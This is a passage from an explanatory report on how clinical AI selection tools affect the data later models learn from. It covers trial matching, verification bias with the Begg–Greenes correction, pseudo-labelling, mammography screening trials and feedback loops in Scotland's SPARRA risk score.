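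The effect on a trial depends on which ratings the screening system uses. A system that checks only the written criteria would treat the labelled patients almost alike. If a hospital used a model to rank eligible patients by how likely they are to finish the trial, homeless patients would be ranked lower. The ranking might be accurate, since people without stable housing face more obstacles to attending visits, but the trial would still produce no evidence about how the treatment works for them. Human reviewers make similar judgements when they turn down matched patients for reasons outside the protocol.

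This test isolates the effect of the label by giving every version the same complete clinical description. Real homeless patients are likely to have shorter and more scattered records, so a model that ignores the word "homeless" could still miss many of them. The near-zero differences in eligibility scores are good evidence against bias caused by the label, but they don't show that recall is equal across real patients.

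### Poor records as a cause

The company Massive Bio tested its trial-matching system over 12 months on real records from 3,804 people with metastatic or progressive cancer. According to CancerNetwork's *Closing the Trial Access Gap* (2026), the system uses language models to extract facts from the records, then applies fixed rules to determine whether those facts meet a trial's criteria. Two oncologists provided the reference answers.

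The system scored 0.82 on F1, a measure that combines recall with *precision*, the share of the system's matches that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The largest gap between groups was about 7 points, between white patients and Black or African American patients, which was within the 10-point limit the researchers had set. They attributed most of the gap to fragmented care histories and missing structured data rather than to bias in the model.

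The effect on a dataset depends on whether the lower F1 for Black patients comes from recall or precision. Suppose precision is 82% for everyone, and recall is 82% for white patients. An F1 of 0.75 for Black patients would then mean a recall of 69%. If they make up 13% of eligible patients, they would be 11.2% of those found. If the gap is entirely in precision, the system finds eligible Black patients just as often but also suggests more wrong matches, and the main effect would be wasted time for the clinicians who check them. The error analysis suggests that recall is at least partly responsible. Missing structured data accounted for 28% of errors and often led the system to overlook eligible patients, according to CancerNetwork.

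Calling this a documentation problem makes sense when deciding what to fix, because retraining the language model won't recover a test result that another hospital never sent. But whatever the cause, the patient is missing from the trial data that a later model learns from. Poor records and a biased model are also not entirely separate causes, because the developers chose to flag incomplete data instead of inferring the missing facts. CancerNetwork warns that this cautious choice may amplify disparities, and Cleveland Clinic's rule for partial matches shows that other choices are possible.

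Poor documentation also affects which members of a group such a system finds. The Black patients it does find will tend to be those with complete records, perhaps because they have had steady insurance or received all their care at one hospital. As with any thinly sampled group, giving these patients more weight can't supply the missing information about the rest.

People make these mistakes too. According to Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*, prescreening errors fall disproportionately on underrepresented patients, whose records are more often fragmented. Research staff in the study were more accurate with AI support, especially on tumor markers and cancer stage. A selector with a 7-point gap could therefore still be an improvement if the staff it replaces have a larger gap.

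### Finding patients whom doctors miss

Manual screening can miss most eligible patients. *Translating evidence into practice* describes a test of TrialGPT, a system that matches patients to trials, on the real records of 149 patients. TrialGPT found 9 of the 11 eligible patients. Manual screening of a smaller set that included all 11 found 4. With so few eligible patients, the exact percentages are unreliable, but staff missed 7 of the 11, so screening could improve a lot.

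The Cleveland Clinic study is the best evidence that a model can also change which patients are found. Over 90 days, routine recruitment identified 14 patients for the amyloid trial. Synapsis AI then read 1,476 records in six days, and after human review 30 patients were ready to recruit, 29 of whom routine recruitment had missed. Of these 30 patients, 36.6% were Black, compared with 7.1% of the 14 found by routine recruitment. Only 60% of the 30 already had a link to a heart failure specialist, compared with 92.8% of the 14.

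The likely explanation is that doctors normally think of a trial when a suitable patient is in front of them, so most participants come from the centers where the investigators work, as Martyn, the study's first author, told Borfitz. A search of the whole record system also reaches people at outlying clinics. This matters medically as well as socially, because Black Americans are more likely to carry a gene variant that causes a hereditary form of the disease. A trial with few Black patients would provide little evidence about how the drug works in that form.

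However, the percentages represent only 11 Black patients out of 30 and 1 out of 14, a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.07). The patients were not randomized, and the two searches covered different periods. The comparison also counts people identified, not people enrolled. Doctors had already recruited ten patients when seven found by the system joined the trial, and by then the site had passed its target. The system therefore changed the trial's data by at most seven people. Cleveland Clinic is an investor in Dyania Health, the company that makes Synapsis AI.

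Unlike the RECTIFIER trial, the study checked some of the rejections. Physicians reviewed a random 200 of the 1,446 rejected patients and disagreed with 2 of the decisions. They agreed with the other 99%, but most rejected patients were clearly unsuitable. Two errors in 200 imply about 14 among all the rejected patients. The system correctly matched 43 patients, so it may have missed about a quarter of those eligible. This estimate is rough because two errors in a sample of that size are consistent with anywhere from about 2 to 50 missed patients.

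Neither figure covers people whom the first query left out. The model never assessed anyone without a diagnosis code, yet cardiologists increasingly see transthyretin amyloid cardiomyopathy as an unrecognized cause of heart failure in older adults. An oncologist in MDLinx's *Inside the shift* similarly says that in cancer care, AI improves selection among patients whom doctors already see but doesn't bring anyone into care.

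The written criteria can exclude far more people than any screening error does. Liu and colleagues built Trial Pathfinder, a tool that uses health records to simulate completed trials. It selects patients using one set of eligibility rules, compares their survival between treatments, and then repeats the comparison with different rules. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design*, summarize the results for lung cancer. Only 30% of patients who had received the treatments met the original trials' criteria. Some common requirements, such as certain lab results, made almost no difference to the measured benefit. Relaxing the criteria with the tool's help doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the relative risk of death by 0.05, so the treatments looked slightly more effective.

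If a hospital adopted such criteria, the increase in eligible patients could outweigh a moderate loss of recall. Suppose a trial's usual rules admit 300 of 1,000 patients and staff find 90% of them, or 270. If looser rules admit 600, a worse selector that finds 70% still identifies 420. The larger group may be skewed, though, and the simulation can use data only from patients who received the treatment and have a recorded outcome. If doctors gave the drug to frail patients only when they seemed likely to cope with it, the records would make the looser rules look safer than they are.

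### US rules on enrolment goals

A US law would require companies to plan for a representative group of patients, but the requirement is not yet in force. Under the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of December 2022, companies must submit diversity action plans for phase 3 and other pivotal trials, with enrolment goals by age group, sex, race and ethnicity, according to RAPS's *FDA misses congressional deadline to update clinical trial diversity guidance*. European Pharmaceutical Review reports that the requirement applies to trials that begin enrolling 180 days after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes its final guidance.

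The FDA released draft guidance on diversity in clinical trials in June 2024. It took the draft off its website after the change of administration in January 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *After White House transition, FDA’s diversity guidance for clinical trials*. AJMC's *FDA Quietly Removes Draft Guidance on Diversity in Clinical Trials* gives the deadline for the final version as June 26, 2025. The process restarted under a court order, but the final version missed that deadline, according to DecenTrialz's *FDA Diversity Action Plan in 2026*, an August 2026 article by a company that sells trial services.

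The agency has since issued different guidance, which Miller and Yang (2026) date to December 15, 2025, in *FDA Issues Final Guidance On Clinical Trial Participation*. The guidance recommends that enrolment reflect the people who will use the drug by age, sex, race and ethnicity, but King & Spalding notes in *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* that it doesn't require diversity action plans. The 180-day period therefore hasn't begun, and IntuitionLabs describes enforcement in 2026 as uncertain.

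Enrolment goals would have given hospitals a benchmark for their screening tools, much as the participation-to-prevalence ratio does after a trial ends. Without these goals, a company can still compare the patients a model finds with the people who have the disease, but it is not legally required to.

### Research cohorts built from extracted facts

Many medical studies analyze existing records instead of enrolling patients. Here a selector has even more influence, because the patients it picks go straight into the dataset without a phone call or consent form. In *Considerations for the Use of Machine Learning Extracted Real-World Data*, Estevez, Benedum and colleagues (2022) describe how this works at Flatiron Health, which compiles cancer records for research. A model extracts a variable from each patient's notes, such as whether the cancer has spread. Researchers then define their cohort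 as all the patients the model marks as positive.

A cohort selected by a model includes some patients by mistake and misses others who belong in it. Estevez and colleagues recommend checking the effect of these errors using a set of records that clinical experts have also read. Researchers compare the missed and wrongly included patients with the correctly classified ones on age, race, treatment and survival, then run the planned analysis on both the model's cohort and the experts'.

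Recall alone can't replace this comparison. Suppose 1,000 patients have metastatic cancer and a model finds 900 of them, who lived for an average of 20 months. The 100 it missed died after an average of 8 months, before their doctors had written many notes. True average survival is 18.8 months, but the cohort's average is 20. If the missed patients had lived as long as the others, the same 90% recall would have caused no error in average survival.

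Estevez and colleagues illustrate their method with a model that identifies patients with metastatic cancer, with recall and specificity above 90%. Its recall is 5% higher for Black patients than for white patients, but its precision is 5% lower. The model therefore misses a smaller share of eligible Black patients, but a larger share of the Black patients it selects don't belong in the cohort. These errors made no difference to estimated survival, but in another study using the same cohort, they could still distort an estimate of how often patients receive a certain drug.

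Most cohorts depend on several extracted variables, and the errors can interact. A model might wrongly record that a patient took a drug, but the patient may still be correctly excluded because a second variable shows an ineligible tumor type. Estevez and colleagues therefore recommend repeating whole analyses as well as testing each variable. They mention a proposed standard of more than 85% recall and more than 90% precision for regulatory use, but note that it has no empirical basis.

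### Trial and cohort data as training data

Researchers already train other models on cohorts like these, and small choices about whom to include can change the results. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cohort Selection Criteria* (Haghighathoseini, Wojtusiak and colleagues, 2026) used the records of about 22 million people in a US COVID-19 database. The researchers tried two options for each of four decisions, such as whether to identify cases by lab test or diagnosis code, which gave 16 cohorts. Two further decisions raised the number to 64. They trained three types of model on each cohort to predict deaths in hospital, kept the models' settings fixed, and tested each model on its own cohort and the others.

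The most influential of the first four decisions was whether to drop patients with no exact admission time on record. Dropping them gives a cleaner 48-hour window for measurements, but it again removes people with incomplete records. The decisions affected accuracy differently by gender, race and ethnicity. People set these rules, so the study doesn't document a selection loop, but it does show that the later model is sensitive to the kind of choice a selector makes.

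Developers have also trained models on trial data for use in new trials. Santana and colleagues trained models of treatment benefit on data from heart failure trials. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe the "digital twins" of the company Unlearn. Its model learns from control patients in past trials, who did not receive the new treatment. For each participant in a new trial, it predicts how the disease would progress without the drug. Researchers can compare the participant's actual outcome with this prediction, so the trial needs fewer control patients.

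A twin will be less accurate for patients who were rare in the earlier trials. In a randomized trial this shouldn't bias the average result, provided the twins only supplement a real control group. The model predicts from data collected before treatment, so its errors are the same on average in both groups and cancel out. Bad predictions do make the result less precise, and a subgroup with bad predictions would need more real control patients than the trial has kept. Smaller control groups would also leave less data for training the next version of the model.

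Models other than the digital twins may select who enrols in a trial. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues cite studies that used AI on medical scans to select "ideal" patients, so that a smaller trial could still detect an effect. In a disease such as Alzheimer's, that could mean enrolling the people with the fastest predicted decline. If a digital twin were then trained on data from that trial's control patients, it would have few examples of slow decline and might predict too steep a decline for people who decline slowly. Each part of this chain exists, but the connection between the parts is an inference.

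## Patients picked for confirming tests

People who never join a trial can still end up in training data through their medical records. But a record often shows a disease only because someone ordered the test that confirms it, such as a biopsy for breast cancer or an angiogram (an X-ray of the heart's arteries, taken through a catheter) for a blocked artery. Such diagnoses are selective labels, and medical statisticians call the resulting problem *verification bias*. Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. Doctors used to decide alone who got the test, but models now influence the decision too.

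Suppose a model reads the records of 10,000 patients and flags 1,000 of them. The hospital tests everyone flagged and 900 of the others:

| | Patients | Truly ill | Tested | Found ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 90 | 900 | 9 |
| Total | 10,000 | 390 | 1,900 | 309 |

Among the tested patients, the model flagged 300 of the 309 who were ill, an apparent recall of 97%. Its true recall is 77% (300 of 390). The disease rate looks like 16% (309 of 1,900) but is really 3.9%. The model also looks worse at clearing healthy people than it is, because only 56% of the healthy people tested had no flag, compared with 93% of all healthy people.

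The developers of a later model have to decide how to handle the 8,100 untested patients. If they drop them, the disease looks four times as common as it is. Many published models instead count untested patients as healthy, according to *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024). In the example, that would put the disease rate among unflagged patients at 9 in 9,000, a tenth of the true rate. The hospital might also stop testing unflagged patients, since recall is already 97% and those tests find only one case per hundred. Measured recall in the next dataset would then be 100%, because nobody would be looking for the cases the model missed.

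Medicine can produce such loops without AI. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* simulates a disease that doctors diagnose more readily in severe cases than in mild ones. Research on the diagnosed cases then underestimates how common and varied the disease is, and doctors who rely on that research miss more of the mild cases.

### The Begg–Greenes correction

The correction estimates the disease rate separately for patients with a positive and a negative result, then applies each rate to everyone with that result, tested or not. As Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, set it out,

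$$\text{recall} = \frac{n_1\,\dfrac{s_1}{s_1+r_1}}{n_1\,\dfrac{s_1}{s_1+r_1} + n_0\,\dfrac{s_0}{s_0+r_0}}$$

Here *n* is the number of patients, *s* is the number who had the confirming test and were ill, and *r* is the number who had it and were healthy. The subscript 1 marks flagged patients and 0 marks unflagged ones. In the example, 9 of the 900 unflagged patients tested were ill, a rate of 1%, which implies 90 cases among all 9,000 unflagged patients. Recall is then 300/(300 + 90), the correct 77%. This amounts to counting each tested unflagged patient ten times, the same inverse weighting that can correct for active learning.

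The correction assumes that, among patients with the same result, those who got the confirming test are ill as often as those who didn't. That would be true if the hospital had picked the 900 by lottery. If doctors had instead picked the patients who worried them most and found 45 of the 90 cases, the formula would give 450 cases and a recall of 40%. If the 900 had mostly been healthy people who asked for a test, and only 3 had been ill, recall would come out at 91%. Even with a lottery, 9 cases are so few that the recall estimate could reasonably fall between about 64% and 88%.

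Arifin and Yusof apply the correction to real data on a heart scan. Of 2,688 patients scanned for coronary artery disease, only 471 had an angiogram. The scan's recall was 97.5% among those 471, and the correction lowers it to 81.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 93%. The interval is wide because only 44 of the 1,265 patients with a negative scan had an angiogram. Five of the 44 had the disease, which the correction scales up to about 144 missed cases among all 1,265. Another method, which allows the chance of an angiogram to depend on the disease itself, estimates recall at 71.2%, but the data can't show which method's assumption is right.

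If the scan result alone determines who gets the confirming test, the measured share of patients with positive scans who are ill is unbiased, and so is the share of patients with negative scans who are healthy. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that this no longer holds once other information about the patient affects the referral.

Correcting for who got tested could be easier when a model picks the patients than when doctors do. If a recorded score alone determined who got a test, an analyst would know every patient's chance of being tested. But in practice a hospital will probably either use a cut-off, which gives everyone below it no chance of a test, or let doctors combine the score with their own judgement, which nobody records in full.

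### Whom doctors test for heart attacks

Doctors' choices about whom to test also leave serious gaps. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, trained a model to predict which emergency patients would test positive for a heart attack, then compared its predictions with doctors' decisions. Doctors tested many patients at predictably low risk, who gained nothing from the test, and left many high-risk patients untested.

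The model learned only from tested patients, so it could have been wrong about the others. Doctors might have seen something reassuring that the records left out. Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked this by tracking what happened to the untested patients. Those the model had rated as high risk went on to have heart problems and to die at high rates. A natural experiment, based on differences in how readily staff on different hospital shifts ordered tests, supported the same conclusion.

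Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. If so, hospital records would contain too few confirmed heart attacks with unusual symptoms. Chang and Wiens also cite older research finding that doctors under-test women for heart disease. A model that sent more of these patients for testing would improve the data as well as their care.

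### Disease that the input cannot show

A model trained on doctors' choices can also rank untested patients in the wrong order. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied this in acute coronary syndrome, a sudden drop in blood flow to the heart. The term covers heart attacks and unstable angina, in which the heart is short of blood but a blood test shows no muscle damage. Some heart attacks leave a clear pattern on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but unstable angina may not.

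An invented example shows how the order can reverse. Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal ECG and 1,000 have an abnormal one. In each group, 50 people have disease that the ECG can't show. Another 150 in the abnormal group have disease that it does show. Doctors test 90% of the patients with abnormal ECGs. When the ECG is normal, they use symptoms and blood tests to decide whom to test, so they test 90% of the people with hidden disease but only 10% of the healthy ones.

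| | Tested | Ill among tested | Untested | Ill among untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG | 140 | 45 (32%) | 860 | 5 (0.6%) |
| Abnormal ECG | 900 | 180 (20%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |

A model that sees only the ECG and learns only from tested patients will conclude that a normal ECG is the more dangerous kind. For the tested patients, that is correct. For the untested ones it is badly wrong. Schubert and colleagues express the effect on hidden disease in terms of odds:

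$$\frac{P(\text{hidden disease} \mid x, \text{tested})}{P(\text{no hidden disease} \mid x, \text{tested})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{a(x)}{b(x)}$$

Here *π* is the share of all patients who have hidden disease, *a(x)* is the chance that someone with ECG *x* gets tested if they have the disease, and *b(x)* is the chance if they don't. For normal ECGs, *a/b* is 9, which raises the rate of hidden disease among tested patients from 5% to 32%. For abnormal ECGs, *a/b* is 1, so the rate stays at 5%.

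In their simulations, the reversal needed both selective testing and hidden disease. They measured it by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random ill patient higher than a random healthy one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. When testing was fully targeted, the AUC among untested patients fell below 0.5 once about 35–40% of cases were hidden, and it was 0.38 when 70% were hidden.

The real data came from two public collections. One has 19,955 ECGs from a hospital in Chongqing, all from patients who had an angiogram, and records the type of disease. The other, Nightingale, comes from the emergency department of an urban academic hospital. It includes 2,437 visits that led to catheterization within 10 days and 65,854 that led to neither catheterization nor a stress test.

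Schubert and colleagues first trained three existing ECG models further on the catheterized Nightingale patients, to predict who would get a stent or bypass surgery. The models did well on such patients, with AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. The untested patients had no angiogram results, so the researchers checked whether the models' scores predicted major heart problems or death within 30 days. The AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478, so patients with higher scores tended to do better.

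They then trained separate models on the Chongqing data for each type of disease and tried them on the Nightingale patients:

| Disease the model learned to find | AUC for that disease, Chongqing | AUC for 30-day events, catheterized | AUC for 30-day events, untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack with a blocked artery | 0.866 | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with the classic ECG pattern (STEMI) | 0.908 | 0.633 | 0.693 |
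| Heart attack without that pattern (NSTEMI) | 0.737 | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.402 | 0.310 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.648 | 0.573 | 0.517 |

Among untested patients, the 30-day event rate rose from 2.7% in the tenth with the lowest blocked-artery scores to 30.5% in the tenth with the highest. For the unstable angina model, the rate fell from 34.3% in the lowest tenth to 5.7% in the highest. For the model of any acute coronary syndrome, the rate was high at both ends of the scale, as if the model had learned both a real pattern and a misleading one.

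The unstable angina result is less clear evidence for the mechanism than it looks, because that model already tended to give catheterized patients with unstable angina lower scores than those without it. Its training data may explain why. Of the 9,390 training ECGs labelled as not unstable angina, about 2,100 came from people having a heart attack. A model could therefore learn to treat an ECG typical of a heart attack as evidence against unstable angina, and would then give low scores to people in danger.

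The three models trained on Nightingale don't have this problem, but their two AUCs measure different things. A frail patient with an abnormal ECG may die within 30 days from a cause that a stent wouldn't fix, and doctors may have skipped catheterization for that reason. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that such events are an imperfect proxy for missed disease. The models clearly fail to identify which untested patients are in danger, but it is less certain how much of that failure comes from selective testing.

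Weighting did not fix the simulated version. When the weights used only the ECG, the AUC stayed at 0.378. When they also used the clinical signs that had prompted testing, it rose to 0.638. Training only on disease that the ECG can show also gave an AUC of 0.638, without weights. But this requires labels that distinguish the types of disease, and doctors would still need another way to find the cases the ECG can't show.

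Differences in inputs may also help explain why Mullainathan and Obermeyer's heart attack model held up among untested patients when these models did not. Their model used patients' wider health records, which contain more of the information doctors consider when they order a test.

### Filling in the missing labels

Chang and Wiens propose replacing the missing labels with a model's own estimates, called *pseudo-labels*. Their method has four steps:

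1. Train a disease model on the tested patients.
2. Train a second model to predict each patient's chance of being tested, using their medical features and their group, such as race or sex.
3. Keep the real label for each tested patient, and give each untested patient the disease model's estimate, such as 0.3.
4. Retrain the disease model on everyone, then repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

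The retraining minimizes

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(Q_i, \hat y_i) + Q_i\,\mathcal{L}(\tilde y_i,\ \hat y_i\,\hat t_i)$$

where *L* is the usual penalty for a wrong probability, *Q* is the real label or pseudo-label, *ŷ* is the new estimate, *t̂* is the chance of being tested, and *ỹ* is the diagnosis on record, which is 0 for anyone untested. The second term lowers the estimates for untested patients, most of all for those who resemble people who usually get tested. For a patient with a pseudo-label of 0.3, the best new estimate is about 0.24 if the chance of testing was 90%, but 0.29 if it was 10%. This is meant to offset the tendency of ordinary training to underestimate disease in groups that doctors test less.

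In one set of simulations with a quarter of patients tested, the pseudo-label method reached a median AUC of 0.787. Counting untested patients as healthy gave 0.657. Training only on the tested patients gave the highest median, 0.815, but its worst result was 0.623, compared with 0.768 for pseudo-labels. Pseudo-labels also produced a smaller difference in accuracy between groups.

Chang and Wiens also used records from 5,301 intensive care patients, about 90% of whom had been tested for sepsis, and hid some of the results according to invented testing rules. The method's median AUC of 0.620 was close to the 0.633 of a model given every label. But 0.633 is not much better than chance, so any method had little performance to recover.

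The method can't learn anything about patients with no chance of being tested. For them the second term stays constant, and the model trains on its own predictions. In the simulations, no method did much to reduce differences between groups when few people were tested. When many were tested, training on the tested patients alone was enough. The method also assumes that the model's inputs include everything that affects both testing and disease, which isn't true of the ECG models. Their first pseudo-labels would come from a model trained on tested patients, so they would probably start with the ranking reversed.

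### Mammograms that a model calls normal

Breast screening offers the best evidence of what happens to people a model passes over. In PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women, a commercial model tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. The tags were only advice, and two radiologists still read every examination. They could choose, case by case, whether to use software that displayed the model's output (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The model also ran in the background for the control group, where neither radiologist used that software.

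Radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations tagged normal. In the AI group, where at least one radiologist had used the software, they found 20 in 154,891, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the control group they found 25 in 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000. The difference between these rates is only borderline significant. Radiologists may have looked less carefully at examinations with a normal tag, which they read in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 for those with no tag or alert. But they called back slightly more of the tagged women in the AI group than in the control group (1.2% against 1.1%). The women in the two groups may also have differed, because radiologists chose when to use the software.

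The model changed which cancers doctors confirmed. It raised an alert when a radiologist had judged an examination normal but the model rated it highly suspicious, and these alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. Much of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never spread, which made up about 21% of detected cancers with AI and 14% without. A later model trained on the AI group's biopsies would therefore learn from more cases of early disease. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of these cancers would have become dangerous, and judging that will take two to three years of follow-up.

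PRAIM thus documents both a model's effect on which women get a biopsy and a change in the resulting data. The company updated its AI models three times during the study, but Eisemann and colleagues report that none of the updates used data from the study. The models' earlier training had partly dealt with selective labels by using later screening rounds to confirm that "normal" images were normal. That check will be weaker if the same model also helps read the later rounds.

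Follow-up over time can supply labels for patients who had no confirming test. A cancer that appears after a normal screening and before the next one is called an *interval cancer* (Lund University, *AI support in breast cancer screening*). The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

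*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result showed that AI support was not substantially worse. Screening caught 80.5% of known cancers with AI and 73.8% without. These figures include cancers missed at screening, so they avoid most of the error in the worked example, but they leave out slow-growing cancers that nobody found during follow-up.

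A trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested a strategy in which no radiologist reads the low-risk examinations. These made up about two thirds of the total, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The strategy found 15% more cancers but also called back nearly 15% more women. For comparison, all 31,301 women's examinations also had a standard double reading, as ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* explains. Radiologists therefore checked even the examinations the model would have excluded. A clinic that adopted the strategy to save work would drop the double reading and lose the labels for any cancers only radiologists would have caught.

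Confirming that someone is healthy takes longer than confirming that they are ill. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a Norwegian study, looked at women whose AI risk scores were in the top 5% but whom both radiologists had cleared. It counted them as free of cancer only after two more negative screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up. The resulting labels are reliable, but they cover only women who return for screening.

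Other trials use a model's score to decide who gets a more sensitive test. For the Swedish trial ScreenTrustMRI, a model scored the mammograms of 59,354 women, and only the 4,103 with the highest scores could join and possibly get an MRI scan (Strand 2026, *Forskningsrapport Fredrik Strand 2026*). *AI (Mirai)-guided supplemental MRI to find breast cancer* describes a US trial meant to offer MRI to about 400 women whom another model rates as high risk, with no comparison group. Both designs make sense for finding cancer with a limited number of scans. But a later model trained on the scans would have no examples of cancers that MRI could have found in women with lower scores, and weighting the existing scans differently could not supply them.

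## Risk scores that change the records they are retrained on

A model can make wrong predictions even when its training data cover every patient and contain no errors. This happens when doctors act on an earlier model's score and their care changes the outcome it predicted, an effect called performative prediction. Suppose 40% of patients of a certain type have an emergency hospital admission each year, and a model trained on their records scores them at 40%. Doctors offer extra care to anyone who scores above 30%, and the care halves the risk, so the next year's records show that only 20% were admitted. A model retrained on those records scores these patients at 20%, the doctors withdraw the care, and the risk returns to 40%.

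| Year | Model learns from | Score | Extra care | Admissions per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No model yet | None | No | 400 |
| 2 | Year 1 | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| 3 | Year 2 | 20% | No | 400 |
| 4 | Year 3 | 40% | Yes | 200 |

Each model fits the patients it learned from but makes wrong predictions for the patients it scores. If the hospital had kept the first model, it would have had 200 admissions in every year after the first. With annual retraining, the average is 300. But a hospital that checked the first model in year 2 would see that it had predicted twice as many admissions as occurred, and would probably retrain it. More follow-up can supply missing labels, but it doesn't help here because no labels are missing.

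### Scotland's score for emergency admissions

One such score, SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission), estimates a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months, on a scale from 1 to 99. Public Health Scotland calculates it every month for about 80% of the population, according to Thoma, Rogers and colleagues in *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*. NHS Scotland's *What is SPARRA?* gives the number as about 4.2 million patients.

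General practitioners (GPs) can look up their patients' scores and plan care, such as closer follow-up, that might keep those patients out of hospital. No score triggers a fixed treatment. Thoma and colleagues explain that GPs have at times had incentives to review patients who scored between 40 and 60, because that range was likely to include people the GPs didn't already know were at high risk.

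The first version of the score dates from 2006. Version 3 has been in use since 2012, and its developers fitted it once and never retrained it. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, by Liley, Bohner and colleagues, describes version 4, which they trained on records of 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018. It predicts either an emergency admission or a death. Its AUC is only slightly higher than version 3's (0.799 compared with 0.781), but the 50,000 people it ranked highest included about 4,000 more who went on to have an emergency than version 3's top 50,000.

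Thoma and colleagues expected version 4 to be in use by 2024. In April 2026, *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, a project page from the Vallejos Group, which helped develop version 4, still described the switch from version 3 as coming soon.

Version 3 could affect version 4 because GPs had access to its scores throughout the years that version 4 learned from. Version 3's own training data was less affected by earlier scores, since the earlier versions covered less than 30% of the population. Suppose some risk factor produces high version 3 scores, GPs respond with extra care, and the care works. In version 4's training data, that risk factor then looks less dangerous than it is. If version 4 simply replaced version 3, patients with the risk factor would get lower scores and might lose the care that had protected them.

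Deprivation could be such a factor. Liley, Bohner and colleagues found that 20-year-olds in the most deprived tenth of areas were admitted to hospital at similar rates to 70-year-olds in the three least deprived tenths. If GPs used version 3 to reach these young people and kept some of them out of hospital, version 4 would learn to give them less priority.

How much of this happened in Scotland is unknown. Version 3 is available to GPs across the country, so no comparable group shows what care would look like without it. The developers did train a later model on records from people whom an earlier model had scored, a link that most other cases lack. But it is still an inference that GPs' responses to the scores changed those records.

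Thoma and colleagues found that version 3's predictions from May 2016 matched actual admission rates well across population groups, which suggests that the effect was modest. If GPs' responses had halved the risk of high-scoring patients, version 3 would have predicted far too many admissions among them. The match is not conclusive, because an ageing population or pressure on other services could have raised the risk over the same years and hidden the benefit of the GPs' care.

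Version 3 also influenced who is in the new training data, through its rules about whom to score rather than through the scores themselves. The developers started with 17.5 million records, each describing one person on one date, and dropped 4.6 million of them, mostly because the person had no version 3 score. Many of these people had no recorded contact with the health service. Leaving aside people who had already died, 3.4% of the excluded records were followed by an emergency admission or death within a year, compared with 8.9% of those included.

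Liley, Bohner and colleagues propose showing GPs the higher of the two scores to avoid underestimating risk. A patient with 40% from version 3 and 20% from version 4 would get 40%. This lowers the AUC slightly, from 0.799 to 0.795, and makes the scores a little less accurate as percentages. In principle, GPs could act on the version 3 score and then on the version 4 score, which would match the conditions under which version 4 was trained, but the developers consider that impractical.

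Taking the higher score is cautious, and sensible for a single update. But if a patient's risk has fallen for some other reason, such as a better drug, version 3 will keep the score too high. Taking the higher score also postpones the problem, since a version 5 would learn from the records of patients whose GPs had seen the combined score.

### What happens after many updates

Several of SPARRA's developers had already studied repeated retraining in theory. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, call it "naive updating" when developers fit each new model to the latest records and swap it in for the old one. For a given type of patient, the scores follow the rule

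$$\rho_e = h(\rho_{e-1})$$

where *ρ<sub>e</sub>* is the score after round *e* and *h(ρ)* is the risk that results when doctors act on a score of *ρ*. If a higher score brings more care, and care lowers risk, then *h* slopes downwards and there is exactly one score that correctly predicts its own effect. Retraining may or may not reach it. If the slope of *h* at that score is −1 or steeper, the scores end up swinging between two values. The worked example is an extreme case, because crossing the 30% line takes a patient from no extra care to all of it.

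The scores can settle if care responds to them more gradually. Suppose the untreated risk is still 40%, but care now increases with the score and cuts the risk by a percentage equal to it. A score of 40% then lowers the risk by 40%, to 24%. The next score is therefore 24%, which brings less care and a risk of 30.4%. That risk becomes the next score, followed by 27.8%, 28.9% and 28.5%, and the scores settle at about 28.6%.

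That final score is accurate, since 28.6% of these patients will be admitted. But the patients would have done better with the original score of 40%, which led to more care and a risk of 24%. A hospital can't afford to give everyone the maximum care, but Liley, Emerson and colleagues also constructed a case with a limited budget in which the settled scores did not lead to the fewest bad outcomes.

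They constructed another example in which doctors move resources from patients who score below 50% to those who score above it. The scores settled for some combinations of patient traits and kept rising and falling for others. An average across all patients could therefore look stable while certain patients gained or lost care with each update.

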